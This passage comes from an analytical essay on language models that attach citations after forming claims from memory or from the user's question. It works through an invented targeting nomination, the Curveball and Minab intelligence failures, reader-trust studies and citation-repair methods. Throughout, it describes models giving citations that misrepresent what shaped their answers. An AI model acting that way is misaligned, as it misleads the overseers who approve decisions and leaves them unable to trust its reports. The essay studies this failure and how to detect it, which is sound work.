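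The two crate reports go back to one resident, whose account the US agency got from the partner country. They look like independent confirmation because they come from different agencies and use different wording. Agencies protect their sources, and each may list the resident under its own code, so a reviewer could read both reports closely and still miss the connection. With even odds at the start and reports as strong as those in the earlier calculations, a reviewer who counts the resident twice would put the chance of error at about 1 in 80 when it should be 1 in 10.

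Report C fully supports the sentence about guards, at least for one night, but the model took the claim from the analyst's question. The analyst had asked about "the guarded rocket store", and the model wrote that men guarded the building and then found a report that fitted. The reviewer sees good evidence for the claim but can't tell that the claim came from the question. The reviewer may also miss reports from four other patrols that passed at night and saw nobody, since the system was looking for a report that matched the claim. This is the only post-rationalized citation in the nomination, and probably the least misleading of the five.

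Someone who knew all this would write a very different rationale. A mechanic works in the building in the evenings. The army used it for storage in 2017. One resident saw men carry crates inside, and one of five patrols saw armed men at the door. The building could still be a rocket store, but it could also be a furniture workshop with night watchmen.

Automated checks would do badly on this example. A support checker that compares each sentence with its source might pass all five citations. A removal test would flag the sentence about guards, and might also flag the crate reports, because if either one were removed, the other would still support the claim. The test would pass the intercept and the database entry because the model did rely on them, though these are the most misleading citations. The example deliberately puts a fault in every sentence, so it shows how the faults can escape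 notice but not how often they would occur.

### Circular reporting and the Iraq estimate

The crate reports are an example of circular reporting, in which one account returns through several channels and appears to confirm itself. Intelligence agencies had this problem long before language models. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US agencies judged that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that virtually all the information had come from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

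The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports from Curveball that it had received through a foreign intelligence service. Someone searching for evidence of mobile laboratories would have found many documents that relied mainly on one man's claims. The commission also criticized the daily briefings for senior officials because their repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

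A few other sources seemed to support Curveball, including an exile whom the DIA declared a fabricator in May 2002. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, still cited the exile's report despite that warning.

Specialists could see that Curveball's reports came from the same man, whereas the reviewer of the invented nomination had no easy way to tell whether the evidence about the crates shared a source. Curveball's reports seemed most strongly corroborated to readers who saw only the summaries.

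A language model could easily make one source look like several. If a search returned five of Curveball's reports, the model could base a sentence on all five and cite each one. Every citation would be faithful, but the sentence would still depend on one dishonest witness. A model could also help by flagging that all five reports came from the same source, but only if the text included a source identifier and someone had instructed the model to check.

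### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in a neighboring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. It put the death toll at 156, including more than 120 children. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths.

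The school had once been part of the compound. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. But sources who had heard the inquiry's preliminary findings told CNN that CENTCOM created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA information (CNN story carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

In a July letter to the defense secretary, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) described press reports that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) went further, writing that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate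 military target".

*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, so the problem wasn't limited to one building in Iran.

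Closer to the strike, the Pentagon's target-development platform also repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", three sources told CNN (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). A separate procedure, target vetting, checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional, and The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether CENTCOM used it before the strike.

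The evidence for this account is good but less varied than the number of documents suggests. The senators and Kaine each took the 2019 remark from press reports, and The Decoder took it from the Los Angeles Times. All three may go back to the same newspaper investigation, so they shouldn't count as three confirmations. The official findings could settle the matter. Investigators sent them to CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would publish them after November 3 at the earliest.

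### Did AI select the school?

No public evidence establishes that it did. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the compound was probably on a target list that the US had built over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

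Other accounts suggest a larger role for AI in the campaign as a whole. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports growing indications that Maven helped find targets, but concludes that a chatbot apparently didn't play a decisive role. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had checked it. US forces clearly used Maven in the war, but that doesn't show that Maven or a language model connected to it picked the school.

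Defense One infers from the strike that Maven let the targeting process run faster than people could validate its steps. The ignored warnings partly fit that explanation, since people usually skip checks to save time. But the database had been wrong for years before the war, and the analyst's remark dates from 2019. A slower process would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to look at the site again.

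None of these accounts mentions a language model writing a rationale or attaching a citation, so there is no basis for calling Minab a case of post-rationalized citation. It shows how a real record can mislead without any such failure. If a model had relied on the target database entry to write that the building belonged to a naval base, and had cited that entry, the citation would have been faithful, because the entry supported the claim, at least as a record of how the US classified the building.

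Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make the mistake, because it can take in more information than people, and an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a system that searches the web and compares what it finds with the database. But a model with access only to the database would have repeated the error. Even access to the 2019 remark might not have been enough, since a search for evidence that the site was military could have missed it.

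### What the approver can still control

Under the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch (2026) summarizes them, an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The approving commander can always refuse a nomination, but needs some sign of what might be wrong to use that power well. In the invented rationale for Building 14, the only visible sign is the date on the database entry.

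Such citations could be worse than none. An officer who sees a rationale without sources has an obvious reason to ask for them. If every sentence has a source, the officer may assume that someone has already checked the rationale. How often this happens in targeting is unknown, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned Albergotti that people could become too reliant on machine outputs and cut critical review short.

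Post-rationalized citations give even a careful approver less control over the conclusion. If the commander doubts the patrol's account in Report C and asks staff to rerun the system without it, the system may repeat the claim about armed guards with a new citation. The same can happen with a claim from the model's memory after an agency withdraws a report.

Whether a model or a person wrote the rationale makes little difference to the nomination's other faults. Either way, the commander would need to know which Varga the caller meant, who uses the building now and who saw the crates. Requiring a second source may not be enough. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. In Minab, people maintained the outdated database, so a check against it might have satisfied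 such a rule and confirmed the error.

### People make these mistakes too

Defenders of these tools can point out that human analysts also confuse people who share a name, trust old records and count one source twice, and that they too can decide first and look for references later. As far as anyone has shown, people produced both the Iraq estimate and the entry for Minab. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention two earlier mistakes by large and careful staffs: the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

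Models may have some advantages as well. Software can require a citation for every sentence, including those a tired officer might leave without a source. A model can go through hundreds of reports in the time an analyst takes to read a few. Staff can also rerun the model with a report removed to see what changes, which they can't do with an analyst who has already read it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who compares models with a perfect analyst, but it doesn't show that the models do better. The web studies showed that an answer can cite a source for every sentence and still cite incorrectly. A human author can also answer questions about a rationale. The analyst who wrote the 2019 remark could have explained what had changed at the site, while a model asked why it cited a report will generate another answer that may not describe how it came to cite it.

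If many staffs use the same model with the same instructions, it could make the same mistake in hundreds of nominations, while separate analysts would be more likely to make different ones. But analysts' errors aren't independent when they all work from the same database, as the old target data in Syria shows. A fair comparison would give analysts and models the same reports, have each write rationales, and count the errors that reviewers miss. No public study appears to have done this.

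The human side of that comparison may also be weaker than it once was. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the job. That shortage makes software that drafts rationales more attractive, but it also leaves fewer people who would know to ask which Varga the caller meant.

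## Which checks and design changes help?

The simplest check on a citation is to open the document and read it. In experiments, few people did this. Citations generally made people trust an answer more, sometimes even when the citations were worthless.

### How often readers check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people recruited online each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Some saw real citations, which software had found by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. Others saw links from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

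Answers with citations received higher ratings than answers without them, but answers with five citations were rated no higher than answers with one. GPT-4 wrote the answers without any documents, so even the real citations were post-rationalized, but they still increased trust. People trusted random citations less than real ones. According to the abstract, random citations were still better than none, but the text directly compares the two only for answers whose citations someone had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55 with random citations, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

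Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). A "check" meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so this figure overstates how often they read the sources. People who checked gave lower ratings, but the study can't show whether checking made them doubt the answer or they checked because they already doubted it.

In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults saw answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links increased trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. This differs from the smaller study's result for random links, perhaps because an invented link can look plausible, while readers may notice that a random link is about an unrelated subject.

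Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't necessarily make them open the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students assess answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references to them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the low rates are consistent with the larger study by Ding and colleagues.

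Showing the evidence for each claim may change readers' trust in a model more than their reliance on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that lists the claims in a scholarly answer alongside their evidence. Each participant used both this interface and an ordinary one for a writing task. They trusted the model less with the new interface, but their reliance on its text did not change significantly. Judging by the test statistic, the study had only 26 participants, and they were short of time, so it could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

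None of these studies tested intelligence analysts or officers who approve targets. Someone who has to sign a target nomination may check sources more often than a paid study participant, or less often when hundreds of nominations are waiting. No public study appears to have measured this, although software could easily log how often reviewers open each source.

### What reading can reveal

A reader who opens the source can catch many unsupported claims, but other faults require information from elsewhere:

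| Fault | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|
| The document does not support the claim | The document |
| The claim goes further than the document | The document, and time to compare the details |
| The document is about another person with the same name | Other records that identify the person |
| The document is out of date | Its date and newer information |
| Two reports come from one witness | The identity of the original source |
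| The answer omits contrary documents | The rest of the search results, and often a wider search |
| The claim came from the model's memory or the user's question | New runs of the model with different inputs |

Khan and Bhuyan argue that post-rationalization defeats the check a careful reader would make, because the reader finds the claim's wording in the cited passage and is reassured. But the passage in their Heath Ledger example would satisfy only a reader who searched it for Ledger's name. Their argument is much stronger when the cited document supports the claim.

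### Exact quotations

Quoting the source makes support easier to check, because the reader can go straight to the relevant words. Yeginbergen and colleagues compared three ways to get exact quotations from small open models:

- The prompt tells the model to copy a passage after each claim.
- While the model writes a quotation, software allows only words that continue a passage in the document.
- The model writes freely, and software then replaces a nearly correct quotation with the closest passage in the cited document.

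They scored how well the quotations matched the evidence marked in each dataset, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Model and dataset | Prompt only | Restricted while writing | Corrected afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 13 | 55 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 6 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 6 | 27 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ASQA | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BioASQ | 29 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ExpertQA | 16 | 27 | 30 |

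The gains were large in most cases, but Gemma got worse on the biomedical questions in BioASQ. The stricter methods also failed fairly often. If a model could not produce a valid quotation after several attempts, the software reported that it could not answer from the documents. This happened about 40% of the time on ASQA. For a target nomination, such a refusal might be useful because it would prompt staff to ask whether any report states the claim.

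An exact quotation proves that the words are in the document, but they may still not support the claim. It is also weak evidence that the model used the document to form the claim. In all three methods the model writes the claim first, so it can answer from memory and then copy a sentence that agrees.

### Selecting and checking the evidence first

Slobodkin and colleagues reversed this order by having the model choose its evidence before writing each sentence. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, combined a similar step with automatic checks. Their system works in three stages:

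1. The model answers from all five retrieved passages. A separate model then tests whether the cited passages support each statement, and the system discards statements that fail.
2. The model looks at each passage separately, decides whether it is useful, and answers the question from that passage alone. The separate model checks these statements too, and software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
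3. The model combines the surviving statements and their citations into a final answer.

Qian and colleagues measured citation F1, a score out of 100 that rewards both supporting every statement and avoiding unnecessary citations. Averaged over four datasets, it rose by 6 to 12 points for each of five open models compared with ordinary prompting:

| Model | Ordinary prompting | VeriCite |
|---|---|---|
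| Llama3-8B | 44.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 50.0 | 57.2 |
| GLM4-9B | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.2 | 57.6 |

The average correctness of the answers changed by less than one point. On ELI5, a set of mostly "how" and "why" questions, it fell by 1 to 2 points for every model, a sizable loss because the original scores were only 11 to 16.

In another experiment, most of the improvement in citation support came from checking claims separately. On one dataset, Llama3-8B's citation score was 77.7 with the full system, 75.4 without the passage-by-passage stage, and 68.9 without the separate checks. The passage-by-passage stage did more for correctness, raising it from 38.6% to 41.6%.

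Selecting evidence first doesn't always help. Qian and colleagues also tested a simpler method that extracts relevant snippets from the passages before the model answers. For all five models, this method's citation scores were 3 to 9 points lower than those of ordinary prompting, perhaps because the extraction left out evidence that the answer needed.

The choice of checker also affected the citation score. On 200 questions, the score was 80.1 with the separate checking model, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 when Llama3-8B checked its own output. But researchers usually calculate this kind of score with a model similar to VeriCite's checker, so the results may favor VeriCite and that checker in particular.

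*VeriCite* could also increase reliance on the cited passages, because the model sees only one passage at a time in the second stage. A statement from that stage can't have come from any of the other four passages, but it could still have come from the model's memory. The model sees all the passages again during the final rewrite, and the paper describes no check after that. Qian and colleagues measured support and correctness, but not whether the cited passages shaped the answer.

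Checking passages one at a time also works less well for claims that depend on several passages together. If one report places a truck at a depot and another identifies its driver, neither report alone supports a sentence about who was at the depot. On questions that required combining documents, *VeriCite* improved the citations, but several models gave slightly fewer correct answers.

### Replacing citations afterward

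*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes a cheaper approach developed at Amazon. After the model writes a claim with its citations, software scores every retrieved document for how well it matches the claim, then replaces the original citations with the same number of top-scoring documents. One version counts the words that the claim and document share. Another gives 80% of the weight to shared words and 20% to how well the document matches the user's question. A third uses a language model that the researchers trained to prefer documents that support the claim.

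For an unnamed commercial model, "Model C", the third version increased the share of correctly cited facts by 13.7%. This is a relative gain, so a share of 70% would become about 80%. The version with weighted word matching increased the share by 13.6% and took about 0.015 seconds per claim. But the same version made the citations of "Model B" worse, and Model B had cited better than Model C to begin with. Automatic replacement may therefore worsen the citations of a system that already cites well.

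The headline result is a 15.5% relative improvement in a broader score, which counts an answer as acceptable only if it meets several standards for relevance, support and completeness. The test had just 50 questions. Most of the paper's gains are multiples of 1/38, which suggests that Model C gave about 38 acceptable answers before the change and 44 after. The six-answer difference could partly be due to chance.

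Replacing a citation can improve support while breaking the link to the document that the model used. Suppose that a model writes "The north bridge is closed to trucks" after reading report A, and cites it:

| Report | Text | Words shared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | Engineers found cracks in the north span and turned heavy vehicles back. | 2 |
| B | Drivers say the north bridge is closed to trucks. | 7 |

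Word matching would replace A with B. Report B states the claim more directly, so a support checker would give the new citation a higher score. But the model got the claim from A. If the agency later withdraws A, staff who search for sentences that cite it will miss this one.

Like other citations added after writing, the new one is necessarily post-rationalized, because the software has no information about which document the model used. This would be true even if the software always correctly identified which documents support a claim.

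In Maheshwari and colleagues' study, auditors found about 80% of Model C's unverifiable facts in retrieved documents that the model had not cited. The researchers say the facts came from those documents, but the model could have written them from memory.

They also suggest using the model's attention patterns to choose citations, which could give some information about which documents the model used. In a demonstration with four questions, attention peaked near the document that held the answer, but they did not develop this into a tested method.

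### Training on removal tests

Chuang and colleagues also choose among citations for a fixed claim, but their method, *SelfCite*, scores each one by adding its necessity to its sufficiency, the two measures from removal tests:

reward = log p(claim | only the cited text) − log p(claim | everything except the cited text)

The experiments began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. For each claim, the model generated ten possible citations, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. This raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 without changing the text of the answers. Training the model on 2,000 examples to prefer high-reward citations raised the score to 77.9 alone, and combining the two methods raised it to 79.1.

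GPT-4o calculated these scores by judging whether the citations supported the answers. The gains therefore show that training on removal tests can improve support, but not that the trained model more often cites the text it used. Checking that would require a separate test, such as altering facts in the cited documents.

The reward also has a useful effect when reports repeat each other. In the earlier bridge example, the claim had a probability of 0.95 with both reports, 0.94 with either one, and 0.30 with neither. Adding an unrelated report C that changes nothing gives these rewards:

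| Citation | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A only | log 0.94 − log 0.94 | 0 |
| A and B | log 0.95 − log 0.30 | 1.15 |
| C only | log 0.30 − log 0.95 | −1.15 |

The reward favors citing both reports, so a reader would see every version that could have led to the claim. But if B repeats A, the reader might mistake the two for independent confirmation. Like other removal tests, the reward also reveals little about claims the model already knows, so it does little to identify post-rationalized citations.

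### Training models to name what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to explain their decisions more accurately. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if the insertion had changed the answer, and for leaving it out otherwise.

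The researchers then measured the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the model mentioned an insertion exactly when it had mattered. For inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The paper also reports 0.66 and 0.61 for phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but its text gives the same figures for another training method that only taught the models to detect influence, so one set may be a mistake.

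The training transferred to new datasets but mostly not to new kinds of influence. Llama3.1-8B, trained on inserted words, reached a correlation of only 0.18 on the phrases about what someone believes, and Qwen3-8B didn't show even this effect. Also, before training began, the researchers labeled which insertions affected the models' decisions. Training can change those decisions, so some of the labels may have become wrong.

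Cheah and colleagues did not test citations, but a similar method could reward a model for citing a report only when removing the report changes the claim. It might also teach a model to disclose that a claim came from the user's question, which would have helped with the claim about guards in the invented nomination. The weak transfer suggests that training would have to include examples of both behaviors.

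Khan and Bhuyan propose a more specific penalty. During training, software would run the planting test and penalize the model whenever its citation moved. This would need no judge model and could take little compute, but nobody appears to have tried it.

The penalty would probably make citations less sensitive to matching words, which could make cited passages more likely to support the answer. It would do less to make the model use those passages when answering, since a model that answers from memory can still pass the planting test. A model might also learn to ignore odd fragments at the end of a passage, or to refuse more questions, so developers would need to vary where they plant the words and track refusals.

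The following table sorts these changes by what they are likely to improve:

| Change | Best evidence for a gain | Support | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 13 to 62 for finding the right words (Qwen3-8B, ASQA) | Usually better | No clear benefit |
| Selecting passages first | 75.4 to 77.7 in citation F1, within *VeriCite* | Slightly better | Plausible, unmeasured |
| Checking claims before the final answer | 68.9 to 77.7 in citation F1, within *VeriCite* | Better | No direct effect |
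| Replacing citations afterward | 13.7% more correctly cited facts for one model | Better for some models | None, and may make it worse |
| Training on removal tests | 73.8 to 79.1 in citation F1 | Better | Intended, unmeasured |
| Rewarding only supported answers (Chen and colleagues) | 31.8% to 4.7% of claims with missing or unsupporting citations | Much better | Probably better |
| Training models to name influences | Correlation from near zero to 0.40–0.54 | Untested | Untested for citations |
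| Penalizing citations that follow planted words | None yet | Plausible | Limited at best |

The scores come from different tests, so their sizes can't be compared across rows. The training by Chen and colleagues has the strongest evidence of improving both support and use, because their agent also depended more on what it retrieved.

### Checks for a summary or nomination

Staff who can't retrain or redesign the model can still check its output. Four checks follow from the experiments and the intelligence cases, and each finds different faults.

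Staff can check whether a cited report mattered by rerunning the system without it. They also need to remove other versions of the report and any earlier summary that repeats it, and reword the question if it suggests the answer. If the claim disappears, the report probably mattered; otherwise, staff should find out what else supports the claim.

Several runs are necessary because answers vary. Suppose a claim appears in 95% of answers with the report and 10% without it. With five runs of each, there is about a 90% chance that the claim will appear at least four times with the report and at most once without it. A nomination with five citations would need 30 runs, or about ten minutes at 20 seconds each. Comparing the answers would take longer, and detecting smaller differences would require many more runs. Researchers have tested removal on models, but no public study appears to have tested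 it as a step in reviewing nominations.

A second reader or model should work only from the cited documents and a neutral question, such as "What do these reports show about who uses the building?" If they see the original claim first, they may just look for words that match it. A different model from the one that wrote the rationale is preferable, since Llama3-8B did poorly at checking its own work in *VeriCite*.

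Having a second reader check the answer against the same documents would catch many unsupported claims, including some that a quick reading would miss. It would not catch errors caused by an outdated database entry or an intercept about someone with the same name, because the second reader would be relying on the same misleading documents. If the second reader is a model, it could also fill gaps in the documents from its own memory.

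In a version of this test by Wallat and colleagues, Command R+ reproduced its original words in less than half of cases when given only the cited documents. Reviewers should therefore compare meanings instead of wording.

In *CiteFix*, two people took two and a half days to audit 50 answers, or about 48 minutes of work per answer assuming eight-hour days. They also judged relevance and completeness, so checking support alone should be faster. At 48 minutes each, a thousand nominations would take 800 hours to review. Staff could do much of this work before a conflict, but they couldn't review in advance the targets they find during one.

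**Listing the documents that the search returned but the answer didn't cite can reveal relevant evidence that the answer left out.** Software can produce this list almost instantly from the system's logs. It might include reports from four patrols that saw no guards, or a newer report that describes the building as a workshop. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that on BioASQ, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two of five documents, although annotators had marked all five as relevant.

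Reading the uncited documents could take much longer than listing them. Some search systems cite only a few percent of the pages they retrieve, so staff would need to put documents about the same person, place and period first. The list would also miss anything the search didn't return, such as a remark in an unconnected database. Researchers have measured how many documents go uncited, but apparently no one has tested whether showing those documents to reviewers prevents mistakes.

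Staff should trace each report to its original source by finding out who saw or heard the event, when, and which other reports repeat that account. For a database entry, they should look for the observation behind it and the date when someone last confirmed it. This check is the most likely to expose the shared witness and the outdated entry in the invented nomination.

Tracing reports to their source may take minutes when they carry a common source number, but days when a partner agency has to answer. Some agencies will refuse to identify their sources, and a correctly traced source can still be lying. The Curveball investigation shows that tracing can reveal after the fact that reports came from a single source, but no public experiment appears to have measured how often tracing changes a decision before it is made.

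| Check | Main cost | What it can miss | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without the report | Minutes of computing, plus comparing the answers | Faults in a report the model did use; claims with other support | On models, but not in nomination reviews |
| Second reader or model | Up to about an hour per answer for a person | Misleading documents; omitted evidence | On models and in audits of web-style answers |
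| List uncited documents | Seconds to produce, possibly hours to read | Documents the search did not return | Only how often documents go uncited |
| Trace to the original source | Minutes to days | Hidden identities; a dishonest source | In investigations, but not in experiments |

When time is short, reviewers should start with the claims that would change the decision if they were wrong. For those claims, they should usually trace the source and look at the uncited reports before rerunning the model. A commander deciding whether to strike a building needs to know who uses it now, but a rerun can show only which documents the model relied on for its answer.
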